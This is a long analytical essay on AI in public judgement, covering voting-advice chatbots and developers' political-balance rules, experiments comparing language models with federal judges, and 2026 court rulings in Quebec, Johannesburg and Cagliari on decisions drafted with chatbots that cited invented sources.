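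Some parties were hardly ever recommended, even to voters whose positions matched theirs perfectly, according to the University of Amsterdam's (2025) account of the test. This is better evidence of bias than the 56% figure, which would be unremarkable if half the test voters held those two parties' views. If a voter agrees with the CDA on every issue and the chatbot recommends the PVV, the recommendation is verifiably wrong.

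The established guides are easier to check than chatbots. In StemWijzer, a voter agrees or disagrees with a list of statements, and the guide compares her answers with the parties' positions. A voter who doubts the result can look up each party's positions and redo the comparison by hand. The guide's makers still influence the result by choosing the statements, because a list with six statements on migration and one on housing favours a different party from a list with the numbers reversed. But all voters and parties can see the list. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy head, cited the lack of such a check as a reason to avoid the chatbots, calling their operation "unclear and difficult to verify" (quoted in The Jakarta Post, 2025).

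Chatbots could still help a voter in ways that a fixed questionnaire can't. She could ask what a party's housing plan would mean for a tenant in Utrecht, or why two parties that agree on nuclear power disagree on wind farms. She could also ask about matters other than policy, such as which parties would govern together. All the major parties had ruled out an alliance with the PVV, which might matter to a voter choosing between it and a party more likely to govern. How much it matters depends on whether she votes to influence the next government or to register her opinion. A chatbot that just names a party makes that choice for her, though it is hers alone to make.

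### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents describing how their models should behave, and both documents deal with contested political questions. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as its formal framework for model behaviour. Its chain of command puts the company's rules first, then instructions from developers who build products on the model, then those from users. Much of the rest is defaults that developers or users can change.

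Two of these defaults apply to political disputes. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes them from an earlier edition of the spec as "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". Both are user-level rules, so a user can ask for a one-sided case for rent control. The same edition forbids helping anyone with targeted manipulation of political views.

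Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* has Claude give balanced perspectives on controversial topics by default, though a business using Claude can turn this off, for instance to produce one-sided material for debate practice. It asks Claude to be wary of promoting its own views and to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. Claude may still share its views and call false claims false, and the constitution condemns "epistemic cowardice", giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy.

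Both documents seem to recommend much the same answer to the question about political violence, one that states the death counts plainly, explains the disputed definitions, and doesn't rule on which side is to blame. They differ more in their intended audience. Anthropic wrote its constitution mainly for Claude, and Yuval Shany, a law professor, objects that it underplays the effects on people. He contrasts it with the Model Spec, which OpenAI wrote primarily for human readers.

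Both companies also test their models for political bias. OpenAI uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics and scores the answers on five kinds of bias. Anthropic uses thousands of prompts covering hundreds of political stances, and published its test so that others could run it. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* reports some of the even-handedness scores: 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models have since replaced all three. Treating two sides alike is a virtue only when both have a reasonable case, and a high score can't show that the developer picked the right questions.

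### Balance as a political choice

The Decoder argues that Claude's supposedly neutral answers are themselves political. Some may include a line about respecting "the importance of traditional values and institutions", which The Decoder takes as a sign that Anthropic is aligning Claude with current political demands in the United States. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* similarly criticizes OpenAI, saying it is naive or disingenuous to suggest that "important context" can be separated from controversy.

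This objection is partly right. Someone has to decide which questions count as contested, and the answer varies by country and decade. A chatbot that gives both sides on the death penalty but condemns slavery reflects a judgment about which debates are over. Balance can also favour existing law, since a reader who comes away undecided about a reform has less reason to campaign for it. Refusing to answer has effects too, because the person who asked may go on believing the last thing she heard.

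Developers defend political balance mainly by citing chatbots' wide reach and human autonomy. Anthropic's constitution says Claude talks with so many people at once that nudging them towards its views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Anthropic also wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair, which is both a commercial and a civic interest. OpenAI cites human autonomy and intellectual freedom as its reasons for having models follow the chain of command even when some people would dislike the result.

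The autonomy argument still holds for questions of value, despite the objection. No answer is free of influence, but a fair account of the arguments over the death penalty lets a reader who cares most about retribution and one who cares most about wrongful convictions reach opposite conclusions. A verdict pushes both readers toward the same conclusion. Giving reasons may not help much, since in the trolley experiment a bare recommendation changed people's minds about as much as one with arguments. The autonomy argument doesn't extend to factual questions such as how many people died in an attack, where presenting two sides would mislead the reader.

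### One company, millions of users

As with AI mediators, a bias does more harm when everyone uses the same system. Suppose a million undecided voters each consult an adviser, and every adviser's slant changes the vote of one client in fifty. If there are a thousand advisers with a thousand clients each, and each adviser is equally likely to lean left or right, most of the 20,000 changed votes cancel out, and the net shift will usually be below about 1,300 votes. If all million voters consult one chatbot, all 20,000 votes move in the same direction, which could decide a close election.

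Evidence from X suggests that Grok's influence is even more modest than this. Bobek and colleagues found that its replies typically reached small audiences and that 76.8% of the users in their data had called on it only once. But their data covered only a sample of exchanges, so many of those users may have called on it more often.

Competition between chatbots offers some protection. On posts that both Grok and Perplexity rated, they agreed 52.6% of the time and gave opposite verdicts 13.6% of the time, so a user who asked both would often find a reason to look further. Competition protects people less if Republicans ask one bot and Democrats the other. The two groups could then disagree about facts as well as policy, and each could cite a chatbot's verdict as support.

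Chatbots may also be displacing fact-checking by volunteers. In a working paper described by Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou projected how many people would have taken part in Community Notes if X had never introduced Grok. Actual participation fell below the projection in the three months after Grok's launch. The projection can't rule out other causes, but if the trend continues, verdicts that once needed the agreement of many volunteers will come from a model that one company can alter.

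Anthropic's constitution suggests three questions to ask about any concentration of power: whether those who hold it gained it fairly, whether they are accountable, and whether they act openly. xAI won its users by offering a popular product, which is a fair way to gain them. It does worse on accountability, because users who think Grok has misjudged a claim can't appeal to anyone outside the company. It also does worse on openness, because the published prompt didn't explain the change that testers noticed in April 2025. Similar questions apply to Anthropic, which publishes the constitution but also writes it, revises it and decides how to train Claude on it.

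Grok has the further problem that its owner takes part in the disputes it judges. The Independent's *Elon Musk calls Grok answer a 'major fail'* notes that X users often ask Grok to check claims by prominent figures, including Musk. Newspaper owners have interests too, and some pressure their editors, but an editor can refuse, or resign and tell readers why.

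## Language models tested against judges

Unlike Grok's verdict on a political dispute, which people can ignore, a judge's verdict binds the parties even if they disagree with it. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago Law School ran two experiments in which a language model decided cases that other researchers had previously given to American federal judges. Both times the model followed the legal rules more closely than the judges had. Whether that made it a better or worse judge depends on what judges are for, which lawyers have argued about for at least a century.

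### The general who supplied an army

The first case comes from an experiment on federal judges attending a programme at Harvard. Spamann and Klöhn's *Online Appendix* reproduces what the judges read. Each judge had 50 minutes to decide a fictitious appeal at the international tribunal for crimes in the Yugoslav wars. The researchers hoped none of the judges knew this field of law.

The defendant was a general who headed his country's army in the 1990s. During the Bosnian civil war, he oversaw the supply of ammunition, fuel, spare parts and training to an allied force, and arranged for his army to keep paying officers who fought for that force. The force shelled and sniped at civilians in one city for three years and massacred hundreds of people in a town the United Nations had declared a safe area. The general knew the force was committing grave crimes against civilians. A trial court convicted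 him of aiding and abetting, which means helping someone else commit a crime, and sentenced him to 27 years.

Both sides accepted these facts. They also agreed that he had helped the force fight but had not aimed his help at the crimes in particular. They disagreed about whether the law required help to be aimed at the crimes, a condition called "specific direction". If it did, he had to go free. The defence warned that without this condition, any leader who armed a foreign army could go to prison for what that army did. The prosecution replied that the condition would protect people who knowingly make atrocities possible.

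The researchers changed two things between versions of the case, which gave four versions in all (a 2 × 2 design). One was the precedent, an earlier decision by the same appeals court. Some judges read a ruling that described aiding and abetting as acts "specifically directed" at a crime, and others read one that rejected the condition. The second was the defendant. Borislav Vuković, a Serb, had gone on to lead a nationalist-sounding party and advise his government on Serb victims of Albanian persecution. Ante Horvat, a Croat, had become vice-chairman of a reconciliation commission, and his lawyers' brief expressed his deep regret at the bloodshed. Their conduct in the war was otherwise almost identical. A judge who simply followed the precedent would have decided as follows:

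| | Precedent requires specific direction | Precedent rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Vuković (less sympathetic) | Acquit | Uphold the conviction |
| Horvat (more sympathetic) | Acquit | Uphold the conviction |

*Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) reports that the precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, while the rates at which they upheld the two men's convictions differed by 45 percent. Law professors surveyed about the experiment had predicted that the precedent would matter more. In their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent and policy but never mentioned what kind of man the defendant was.

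In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the same case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The precedent strongly affected its decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students in the same experiment had behaved in much the same way. The model might have read about the real case behind the fictitious one, but remembering its outcome would not explain why the model's answer changed with the precedent.

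Posner and Saran then tried to make the model behave more like the judges by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by telling it to consider sympathy. According to their post *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, which Claude drafted from the paper and they lightly edited, GPT-4o would acknowledge the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant. The post concludes that formalism is deeply embedded in the model's "architecture", but a few failed prompts can't establish that, because further training might have changed the model's behaviour where instructions didn't.

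The human results also need caution because the sample was small. Posner and Saran report 31 judges (32 in the original paper), so each comparison was between two groups of about 16. With groups that small, two rates must usually differ by about 33 percentage points before chance is an unlikely explanation. If the precedent had swayed one judge in five, the experiment would probably have missed it. The precedents were also weak by design. For one of them, the defence could argue that the commander, unlike the general, was present at the crime scene and helped his own army.

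"Sympathy" also doesn't fully describe what the researchers varied, since the two men differed in nationality as well as in remorse and later career. American judges who remembered news reports of the siege of Sarajevo may have been more willing to convict a Serb, a bias that could not be defended as mercy.

### A car accident and a choice of law

The second experiment used a much more ordinary case. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) had 61 federal judges decide a dispute over a car accident, again in about 50 minutes. The accident happened in one state, both parties lived in another, and the court sat in a third. The judges had to choose which state's law governed the claim, and the choice mattered because one law capped the damages.

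American states differ in how they choose which state's law applies to an accident. Some apply the law of the place where the accident happened, which is a rule because the location alone determines the answer. Others apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which is a standard because someone has to weigh the connections. For example, if two Nebraskans collide in Kansas, Kansas law applies under the rule, but Nebraska law may well apply under the standard because both drivers live there.

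Klerman and Spamann tested judges with eight versions of a case about an accident. The versions varied whether the court was in Wyoming or South Dakota, whether the accident happened in Kansas and the parties lived in Nebraska or the reverse, and whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic. They found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the judges, and no evidence that sympathy did.

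Posner and Saran gave the same test to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, in their second paper, *Silicon Formalism*. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result in 100% of cases, compared with 52% for the judges. According to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report on a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, some judges made factual or legal mistakes, while the AI models made none.

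A score of 52% is close to the 50% expected from tossing a coin between the two laws, but judges with a settled policy could score the same. If every judge ignored the cap because they thought injured people should be fully compensated, they would be right in the half of cases where the uncapped law applied and wrong in the other half, scoring 50% without making any careless mistakes. Some judges apparently did lean this way. In the 2021 version of their paper, Klerman and Spamann say that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap. In a later summary, Spamann and Klerman (2023) report some bias towards plaintiffs under both the rule and the standard.

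GPT-5's perfect score also has a narrower meaning than the comparison suggests. The 61 judges were separate people who could each go wrong differently, while GPT-5's score came from running one model repeatedly. Those runs show how reliably the model handles this problem, but a model that had misunderstood the law could have been wrong just as consistently.

### Errors or discretion

On one reading of these experiments, the judges made mistakes and the models didn't. This reading is most convincing for the war crimes appeal. The general's later work on a reconciliation commission has no bearing on whether he aided a massacre in 1995. It might justify a shorter sentence, but the appeal was only about guilt. If two men did the same thing under the same law, and one went free because his lawyers wrote a gracious paragraph, the other has been treated unjustly.

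The judges' silence makes this worse, because nobody can appeal against a reason that a judge left out or perhaps never noticed. If a judge wrote "the defendant has shown remorse, so I acquit him", a prosecutor could appeal, because everyone could see that the reason was bad. Kieffaber (2025) is among those who would welcome machines as judges. He addresses textualists, who think judges should apply the words of a law as ordinary readers would understand them, and compares the arrival of language models in court to the chess computer Deep Blue's defeat of Garry Kasparov.

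Posner and Saran favour the opposite reading, that departing from rules is part of a judge's job. Norton (2025), a federal bankruptcy judge writing with a colleague, quotes their claim that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because judges can depart from a rule when it would produce a bad outcome. Claude drafted a post saying that AI could be valuable in cases that call for strict application of rules, and the authors inserted a comment that they doubted there were many such cases.

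Laws need some discretion. A legislature that bans vehicles from a park rarely thinks about ambulances that may need to enter. Many laws deliberately use standards, such as a duty to drive with "reasonable care", because no list of rules could cover every road and every kind of weather. *Silicon Formalism* counts any departure from the law as an error, as Klerman and Spamann had done, but concedes that a judge applying a standard may be using discretion that the standard allows.

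Posner and Saran also infer that GPT-4o is a worse judge than professionals because it decided like law students, who are not better judges than professionals. Posner asked his audience in April, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Their conclusion doesn't follow. Trainee surgeons may wash their hands more carefully than senior surgeons, and that would be no reason to think less of hand-washing. Experienced judges surely do many things better than students, such as telling when a witness is lying, but the experiment didn't test any of those things.

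The results give only limited support to the view that judges depart from the law because it gives them discretion. If they do, they should depart more often under a standard than under a rule. Klerman and Spamann found only weak evidence of such a difference, and judges who were supposed to weigh each state's connections tended to choose the place of the accident anyway, as the older rule required. Ignoring the damages cap looks more like a deliberate attempt to be fair to an injured person. But a legislature had presumably debated that cap, and a judge who thinks it unfair has no obvious right to set it aside for one plaintiff.

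### What this means for a machine that assigns blame

If the judges simply erred, a system that applies the rules would treat defendants more equally, and a Serb general could expect the same verdict as a Croat one. But the system could be only as fair as the rules it was given. The war crimes appeal was before the same court that had set the precedent, and such a court sometimes has to decide whether its earlier decision was right. GPT-4o's verdict depended on which ruling it was given. It was reporting what the tribunal had said about suppliers of arms, and the tribunal had already answered the moral question of what a supplier owes to the people those arms kill.

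If the judges were using discretion well, a system that can't do the same should not make the final decision about blame. Suppose a delivery driver breaks the speed limit to get a choking child to hospital and hits a parked car. Speeding is an offence and the facts are clear, yet most people would want someone to be able to say that he did nothing blameworthy. A developer could train a model to make such exceptions, but then a private company would be deciding how lenient the model should be in every court that used it.

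Posner accepts that some cases are so close that a decision either way is defensible. In those cases, he said, he would want "a human to flip the coin", so that people could argue about the result. They can do so because a judge has colleagues, a court above her and a reputation, and he lists this institutional setting as one of three obstacles to replacing judges. Another is that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision. He calls the third "the paradox of the official story". Models learn law largely from published opinions, in which judges explain their rulings by rules and precedents. If judges' real motives differ from their published ones, as Spamann and Klöhn's results suggest, a model trained on the opinions learns to judge the way judges say they do.

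That explanation for the models' formalism is plausible, though none of the experiments tested it. It also doesn't settle the dispute, because a person who thinks judges should follow the reasons they publish will be glad that a machine follows them.

### Volokh's persuasion test

*Chief Justice Robots* (Volokh, 2019) proposed a test of whether a machine is fit to judge, years before any model could have attempted it. Eugene Volokh, then a law professor at UCLA, imagined competitions in which software and human judges write opinions on the same cases. A panel of human evaluators would decide whether the software's opinions were at least as good as a human's, according to Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018). Volokh argued that if the software's opinions are persuasive enough to win regularly, and if it can be protected against hacking, people should in principle accept it as a judge,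 even though no human judgement lies behind its opinions. In his view, it would be no less reliable than a human judge, and cheaper.

The proposal has an advantage over the accuracy scores that researchers gave Delphi. Nobody has an answer key for hard legal cases, but experienced lawyers can compare two opinions and say which deals better with the statute, the precedents and the losing side's best points. Volokh can also answer the objection that software doesn't think by replying that nobody can inspect a human judge's thoughts either, so litigants have to rely on what she writes.

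But the test would miss the kind of bias Spamann and Klöhn found in judges. Those judges wrote legal-sounding reasons, and a panel reading any one of their opinions would have had no cause for suspicion. The effect of the defendant's character appeared only when the researchers compared decisions in cases that were identical in every other important respect. A language model biased against Serbs could likewise win every competition it entered, and the more persuasive its opinions were, the harder its bias would be to notice.

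Volokh could fix this by adding matched cases to the competition and disqualifying any system whose verdict changed with the defendant's nationality. Based on the war crimes appeal, GPT-4o might do better on that test than the judges. A second weakness is harder to fix. A good language model, like a good lawyer, can write a persuasive opinion for either side. If one system wins the prize for an opinion upholding the general's conviction, and wins it again for an opinion acquitting him, the panel has learned that the system writes well but not whether to trust its choice of verdict.

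Estlund's question "what makes you boss?" implies that a machine that chose well would still need a right to decide. Volokh would have to answer that a legislature could appoint it, much as it creates other offices. Passing the persuasion test would then be a qualification for the job, which is a more modest and more defensible use of the test.

### One question in nine wordings

A judge should not change her mind because a lawyer rewords the same question. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, described asking chatbots about the meaning of "landscaping" in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, a case about an insurance policy and an in-ground trampoline. He concluded that models might help judges find a word's "ordinary meaning", alongside dictionaries, though the answer did not decide the case. Some scholars use the term *generative interpretation* for a bolder version of this,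 which *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) describes as handing the task of interpreting a legal text to a language model instead of a judge.

In *Not ready for the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested how much such answers change with the wording of the question. They asked 15 models whether the policyholder was covered in each of 138 invented insurance disputes, phrasing each question in nine ways that should all lead to the same conclusion about coverage. One version asked for a "yes or no" answer, another reversed the order to "no or yes", and others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that the policyholder was, or was not, covered.

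Only nine of the 2,070 model-dispute pairs produced the same judgement under every wording. The models' answers matched those of 1,338 American participants only weakly or moderately. On the plain yes-or-no question, six of the models each gave the same answer in at least 127 of the 138 disputes.

The figure of nine out of 2,070 makes the models look more erratic than some of them were. Much of the test consists of negations, so a model that always says "yes" and always picks the first option when given a choice will split five to four on every dispute. One of the smallest models split this way on 129 disputes. GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, gave the same judgement under at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 disputes. The human participants did not answer all nine wordings, and some would surely have been confused by "do you disagree that John is not covered?"

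Most of the 15 models were small, and none was a "reasoning" model, a newer kind that works through a problem at length before answering. GPT-5's perfect record on the accident case suggests that newer models can be far steadier. *Contract MadLibs*, by Hoffman, a legal scholar who has argued for generative interpretation, provides further evidence. It describes hiding a term in real contracts and asking people and recent models to pick the missing words from four options, so guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. Lay readers were right about half the time and practising lawyers mostly did better, but the models were right nearly nine times in ten. Contracts copy a great deal from one another, so this partly tests how much standard drafting a model was trained on, but it does suggest that models can identify what contracting parties usually mean.

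However, models that are each consistent can still disagree with one another. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports an experiment in which five advanced models made 158,388 decisions advising people on whether to break a contract. Suppose a merchant has promised timber to a carpenter for $10,000, and another buyer offers $15,000. The carpenter can get the same timber elsewhere for $11,000. If the merchant breaks the contract and pays the carpenter $1,000, the carpenter is no worse off and the merchant gains $4,000. Some economists of law think he should break the contract, while others think he should keep his promise.

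In the basic version of the experiment, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Each model was about as consistent as a judge could be. A court that adopted either one would take a side in an old moral dispute about promises, possibly without knowing it.

### The choices behind an "objective" answer

In *Against AI Jurisprudence* (2025), the philosopher Dasha Pruss and the law professor Jessie Allen say they think better models would not solve the problem. Even if a model could one day predict perfectly what ordinary people take a legal text to mean, they give three reasons why judges should not rely on it.

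First, using a language model doesn't remove the judge's discretion. Critics have long accused textualists of picking the dictionary that suits them. In 2022 a judge in Florida struck down the federal mask mandate on public transport partly because she decided that "sanitation" meant cleaning things, not keeping them clean. She cited a search of a large collection of texts, but researchers who analysed the word's use reached the opposite conclusion. A judge who uses a chatbot has to choose the model, the wording of the question and how much of the case to describe. Purushothama's results show how much the wording can matter, and the experiment on broken contracts shows the same for the choice of model.

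Newsom thinks models are probably harder to manipulate than dictionaries if the judge documents her questions. Publishing the questions would help, since the losing party could test other wordings. But it would not reveal the versions the judge had tried and discarded unless she published those too.

Pruss and Allen's second argument is that applying a law always involves values. Hardly anyone thinks a sign saying "no vehicles in the park" bans prams, even though a pram fits the dictionary definition of a vehicle as a means of carrying something. People read the sign with some idea of the harm it is there to prevent. A model may well give the sensible answer about prams. But when people disagree about the harm, say over electric scooters, a model might predict that 58% of the public would call a scooter a vehicle, and the judge would still have to decide whether the council should be able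 to fine a teenager for riding one.

Their last objection is that such a prediction carries no democratic authority even when it is right. Citizens elect legislators to make laws, and nobody has voted to let a simulated opinion poll complete them. This objection seems to overlook fair warning. People have to obey laws as they read them, so it seems unfair to punish a rider under a meaning of "vehicle" that no ordinary reader would have guessed. The public's understanding of the word is therefore good evidence of whether the rider had fair warning, and a model that predicted that understanding well would be useful on that point.

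The argument is stronger against letting the prediction settle the case. It also applies to dictionaries and surveys of real people, as Pruss and Allen would agree, since they are arguing against the idea that judging can be reduced to finding facts. A judge who rules that scooters are vehicles has to take responsibility for that choice. If she cites only the model's prediction, the rider learns what a machine predicts his neighbours would think, but not why he has to pay.

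## Courts reviewing decisions that a chatbot helped to write

Some judges and arbitrators now use chatbots to help write their decisions, and people who lost their cases have asked other courts to overturn the results. They argue that a machine nobody had appointed did the judging. Courts in Quebec, Johannesburg and Cagliari dealt with such complaints in 2026. The judges who addressed the question agreed that a person must decide, but they differed on how to tell whether a person had done so.

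### A late claim and five false sources

The most detailed ruling is the Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (22 April 2026). Osman, a company that houses adults who need care, wanted about C$1.2 million from a Montreal health authority for a period when it had places available but received no payment. The authority gave its final refusal in November 2021. A national agreement then gave Osman 90 days to send a written notice of disagreement, but ARIHQ, the association that represents such companies, sent one only in August 2024.

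The dispute went to an arbitrator, a private judge whom the two sides picked from a list of ten. He heard them for half a day in July 2025 and dismissed the claim as too late. In his own reasoning he relied on five sources:

| Source he cited | What he cited it for | What the court found |
|---|---|---|
| A 2016 article by a legal scholar | Courts should not confuse agreed deadlines with statutory ones | Nobody could find it |
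| A 2005 Court of Appeal ruling | Clear and reasonable deadlines are valid | It does not exist, and its number belongs to another case |
| A 2011 Superior Court ruling | The parties must respect a deadline they negotiated | The same |
| A 2002 Court of Appeal ruling | An agreed deadline differs from a statutory one | The same |
| A 2018 arbitration award | Arbitrators had accepted a 30-day deadline in a contract | It does not exist, and a similar reference leads to a case about a deadline set by statute |

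Language models often invent sources like these, which look genuine until someone searches for them. The award cited other cases only where the arbitrator summarised each side's arguments.

Osman and ARIHQ could not win just by showing that the arbitrator had misread the law. Quebec allows no appeal from an arbitrator's award, and a court may set one aside only for a few listed reasons, which do not include legal error. The result was also defensible. In 2012 Quebec's Court of Appeal had enforced a clause that required a building contractor to give notice of a claim within 120 days. The arbitrator had called Osman's deadline a "forfeiture", which only legislation can create, but a contract can validly require notice without creating a forfeiture. The court reviewing the award therefore rejected the argument that it was contrary to public policy.

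### From choosing an arbitrator to a finding of delegation

One of the listed reasons is that the arbitration did not follow the proper procedure. Judge Martin Sheehan started with the parties' right to choose who decides their dispute. People pick an arbitrator for expertise and integrity, so they are entitled to expect that person to make the decision.

Sheehan argued that writing the reasons is part of deciding. He quoted the Court of Appeal's remark that judges often discover that a first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it. An arbitrator must also keep deliberations secret, so that the award reflects his opinion alone. Sheehan concluded from these points, and from the need for public confidence, that the arbitrator must draft the decision himself.

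The health authority replied that nobody had provided expert evidence of AI use. Sheehan answered that civil cases require proof only on a balance of probabilities. Every source behind the arbitrator's reasoning was fictitious, so Sheehan found that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and given up his role of reviewing the result. He set the award aside and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

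Sheehan added that using AI to draft an award, or citing a wrong reference, does not void the award by itself. A court has to weigh how serious the breach was and how much it affected the award, and it might overlook a chatbot's help on a minor point. He thought this breach was serious because the invented cases were central to the reasoning, so a party could reasonably believe that a proper check would have made the arbitrator reconsider.

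His reasoning may matter outside Quebec. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* describes the ruling as apparently the first in which a state court set aside an award drafted by AI. It also notes that the Quebec provision closely resembles one in the New York Convention, the main treaty on enforcing arbitration awards abroad.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference from false citations to delegation. If the arbitrator read the agreement, saw that a 90-day deadline had passed more than two years earlier, decided that the claim was late, and only then asked a chatbot for supporting cases, he was careless but chose the outcome himself. Sheehan's view that reasons are part of the decision partly answers this objection, but it better supports a finding that the arbitrator failed to do his own reasoning than a finding that a machine decided the case.

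Sheehan's conclusion that the breach probably had a significant impact on the outcome is also hard to reconcile with the genuine precedent he had just discussed. Another arbitrator had decided the same issue differently, though, so real research might have changed this arbitrator's mind. I think the order is easier to defend on the ground that arbitration has no appeal, so nobody else will examine the law if the arbitrator doesn't.

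Some of Sheehan's general warnings about AI fit older software better than language models. He said programs follow programmed logic to a predetermined result, which makes them too rigid for decisions that need discretion. A language model has no such fixed rules, and its answer can change with the wording of a question. But the outcome of the case didn't depend on this description, because the parties had appointed a particular man. The legal position would be different if they had agreed in advance to let AI draft the award.

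### An appeal court that could decide again

On an ordinary appeal, the higher court can reconsider the case, so how the first decision was made matters less. Sheehan had accepted that an appeal court might uphold an error-free decision despite a breach like the arbitrator's. In July, three judges of the High Court of South Africa in Johannesburg did much the same in *FJL v TGO* (2026).

A wealthy divorced father had stopped paying his two children's private school fees and asked the court to move them to a public school. An acting judge, a lawyer serving temporarily as a judge, ordered that they stay. He later ruled that his order should apply while the father tried to appeal it, and the father challenged that second ruling.

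Lawyers for both parents agreed that the second ruling contained eleven false or garbled references. Some were real cases with the wrong reference number, and some were quotations that joined passages from different judgments. The acting judge cited one case, "Lubbe v Volkswagon SA", in several paragraphs, but it did not exist. In some places he named the mother's advocate as the source of a wrong reference, but she had supplied none of them.

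Judges Wright and Mahosi held that the order was correct and declined to discuss AI. Judge Opperman agreed with the result but wrote separately. She thought AI was the most plausible explanation for the Lubbe case, but she made no finding that the acting judge had used it, because he had not been able to give his side. If she had been able to conclude that "the true decision maker was a machine", she would have found a breach of the father's constitutional right to a fair public hearing before a court.

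Opperman then applied the genuine law to the facts herself, and the appeal failed. She agreed with the acting judge that the father had created the crisis by letting the children's enrolment lapse. She also found that moving them during the school year to a school that taught in Afrikaans instead of English would cause them lasting harm.

By then judges who had considered the actual law had decided the father's case, which his lawyers said had not happened before. But an appeal helps only people who can afford one, and it doesn't settle who answers for the first ruling. Opperman sent her judgment to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates South African lawyers, and asked it to investigate. The constitution's procedure for removing judges covers only permanent ones, and an acting judge who performs badly is usually just not appointed again.

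Opperman also quoted a much stricter rule that India's Supreme Court had laid down earlier that month. The rule treats a decision as "no decision in the eyes of law" if even an "iota" of invented material entered into it, whether or not the material affected the result. This is easy to apply, because nobody has to find out what the judge was thinking, but it can also punish the wrong person. In the Johannesburg case, the mother would have lost an order that three appeal judges thought correct, and the children's school would have been in doubt again, because of citations that her lawyers had never supplied.

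In *Phillips v. Parlade*, the court decided only the question of judicial immunity, so the case does not help with the question of delegation. Judicial immunity generally protects judges from lawsuits over their judicial acts, even badly performed ones, so a court can apply it without asking whether a person or a chatbot did the reasoning.

### The pasted reply in Oristano

Nobody produced a chatbot's reply in Quebec or Johannesburg, but an Italian judge left one in a judgment. L'Unione Sarda's *L'AI indossa la toga* reports that a civil ruling from Oristano, in Sardinia, contained the line "Perfect. I'll build you the reasoning paragraph in the style of a judgment". The losing company appealed.

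The Court of Appeal in Cagliari upheld the judgment in the summer of 2026, and the case attracted wide attention in October. According to La Verità's *Giudice usa l'Intelligenza artificiale, il collega lo grazia*, the court accepted that the judge had used generative AI in drafting, but held that this did not prove the judge had delegated interpreting, assessing and deciding, which the law reserves to judges. The company has taken the case to Italy's Supreme Court. Its lawyers plan to argue there that pasting in part of the conversation was a gross error, according to TVN24's *Skorzystał ze sztucznej inteligencji. Teraz sprawa trafiła do Sądu Najwyższego*.

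The rest of the pasted line gives the appeal court's view some support. It offers a paragraph consistent with the approach "you want to adopt", which suggests that the judge had already chosen a direction. This is weak evidence, because chatbots readily produce such phrases. But the company was the one alleging delegation, and a single pasted line doesn't show who decided that the company should lose.

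Giampaolo Di Marco, who leads an association of Italian lawyers, called the ruling blatantly contradictory, because courts have penalised lawyers for filing documents with invented precedents. The comparison is only partly fair, since those lawyers gave a court false law, whereas the newspapers report no false citations in the Oristano judgment. That difference probably also explains much of why the Quebec court found delegation without seeing any conversation with a chatbot, while the judges in Cagliari had part of the conversation and found no delegation.

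Italian rules call for more openness than the company got in Oristano, where it learned about the chatbot only because of a copying mistake. The country's judicial council issued its *Raccomandazioni sull'uso dell'intelligenza artificiale nell'amministrazione della giustizia* in October 2025 and updated them in July 2026, according to Iannone (2026). The 2025 version allows AI to support the preparatory stages of a decision but not to replace them. It also requires that people can check and contest what the system produced, and that both sides have the same information.

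### Who chose the outcome, and who found the reasons

Sheehan, Opperman and the Cagliari court all asked, in substance, whether the appointed person had exercised their own judgement. The question sounds simple, but a judge can use a chatbot in ways that leave her with very different amounts of the work. Suppose she has to decide whether a builder must repay a deposit:

| What she asks the chatbot | Who chose the outcome? | Who found the reasons? |
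|---|---|---|
| "Here are my conclusion and my reasons. Make them clearer." | The judge | The judge |
| "The builder must repay. Write the reasons." | The judge | The chatbot |
| "Here is the file. Who should win, and why?" | The chatbot, unless she reconsiders it | The chatbot |

Everyone would probably accept the first request, and reject the third if the judge simply signed the answer. They would disagree about the second. It could satisfy the Cagliari court, since the judge decided who should win, but it fits badly with Sheehan's reasoning, because the judge never tested her conclusion by trying to justify it. A chatbot can argue well for either side, so she may never learn that her first impression was wrong.

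The Canadian Judicial Council's guideline, which Sheehan cited, forbids judges from delegating their decision-making authority to an assistant or a computer program. The sentence he quoted doesn't mention drafting. His wider rule depends on treating reasons as part of the decision, which makes sense for a disputed point of law but less so for a paragraph that only sets out the dates.

The third request isn't always delegation either. A judge who reads the chatbot's answer sceptically, goes back to the contract, looks up each case and then agrees has made her own judgement, though only after seeing the chatbot's. The danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. She may believe she agreed independently when the draft had already determined which facts seemed important to her.

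### What courts allow human assistants to do

The Quebec Superior Court accepted that arbitrators may use research assistants, clerks and translators, consult colleagues, and refer to notes prepared by the parties' lawyers. It drew on the maxim that a person who holds a delegated power may not delegate it again. Others may help with the drafting, but the decision-maker must remain responsible for it, and nobody else may take it over. The law firm Gowling WLG summarises the limit as the point where someone or something else takes over the reasoning and writing.

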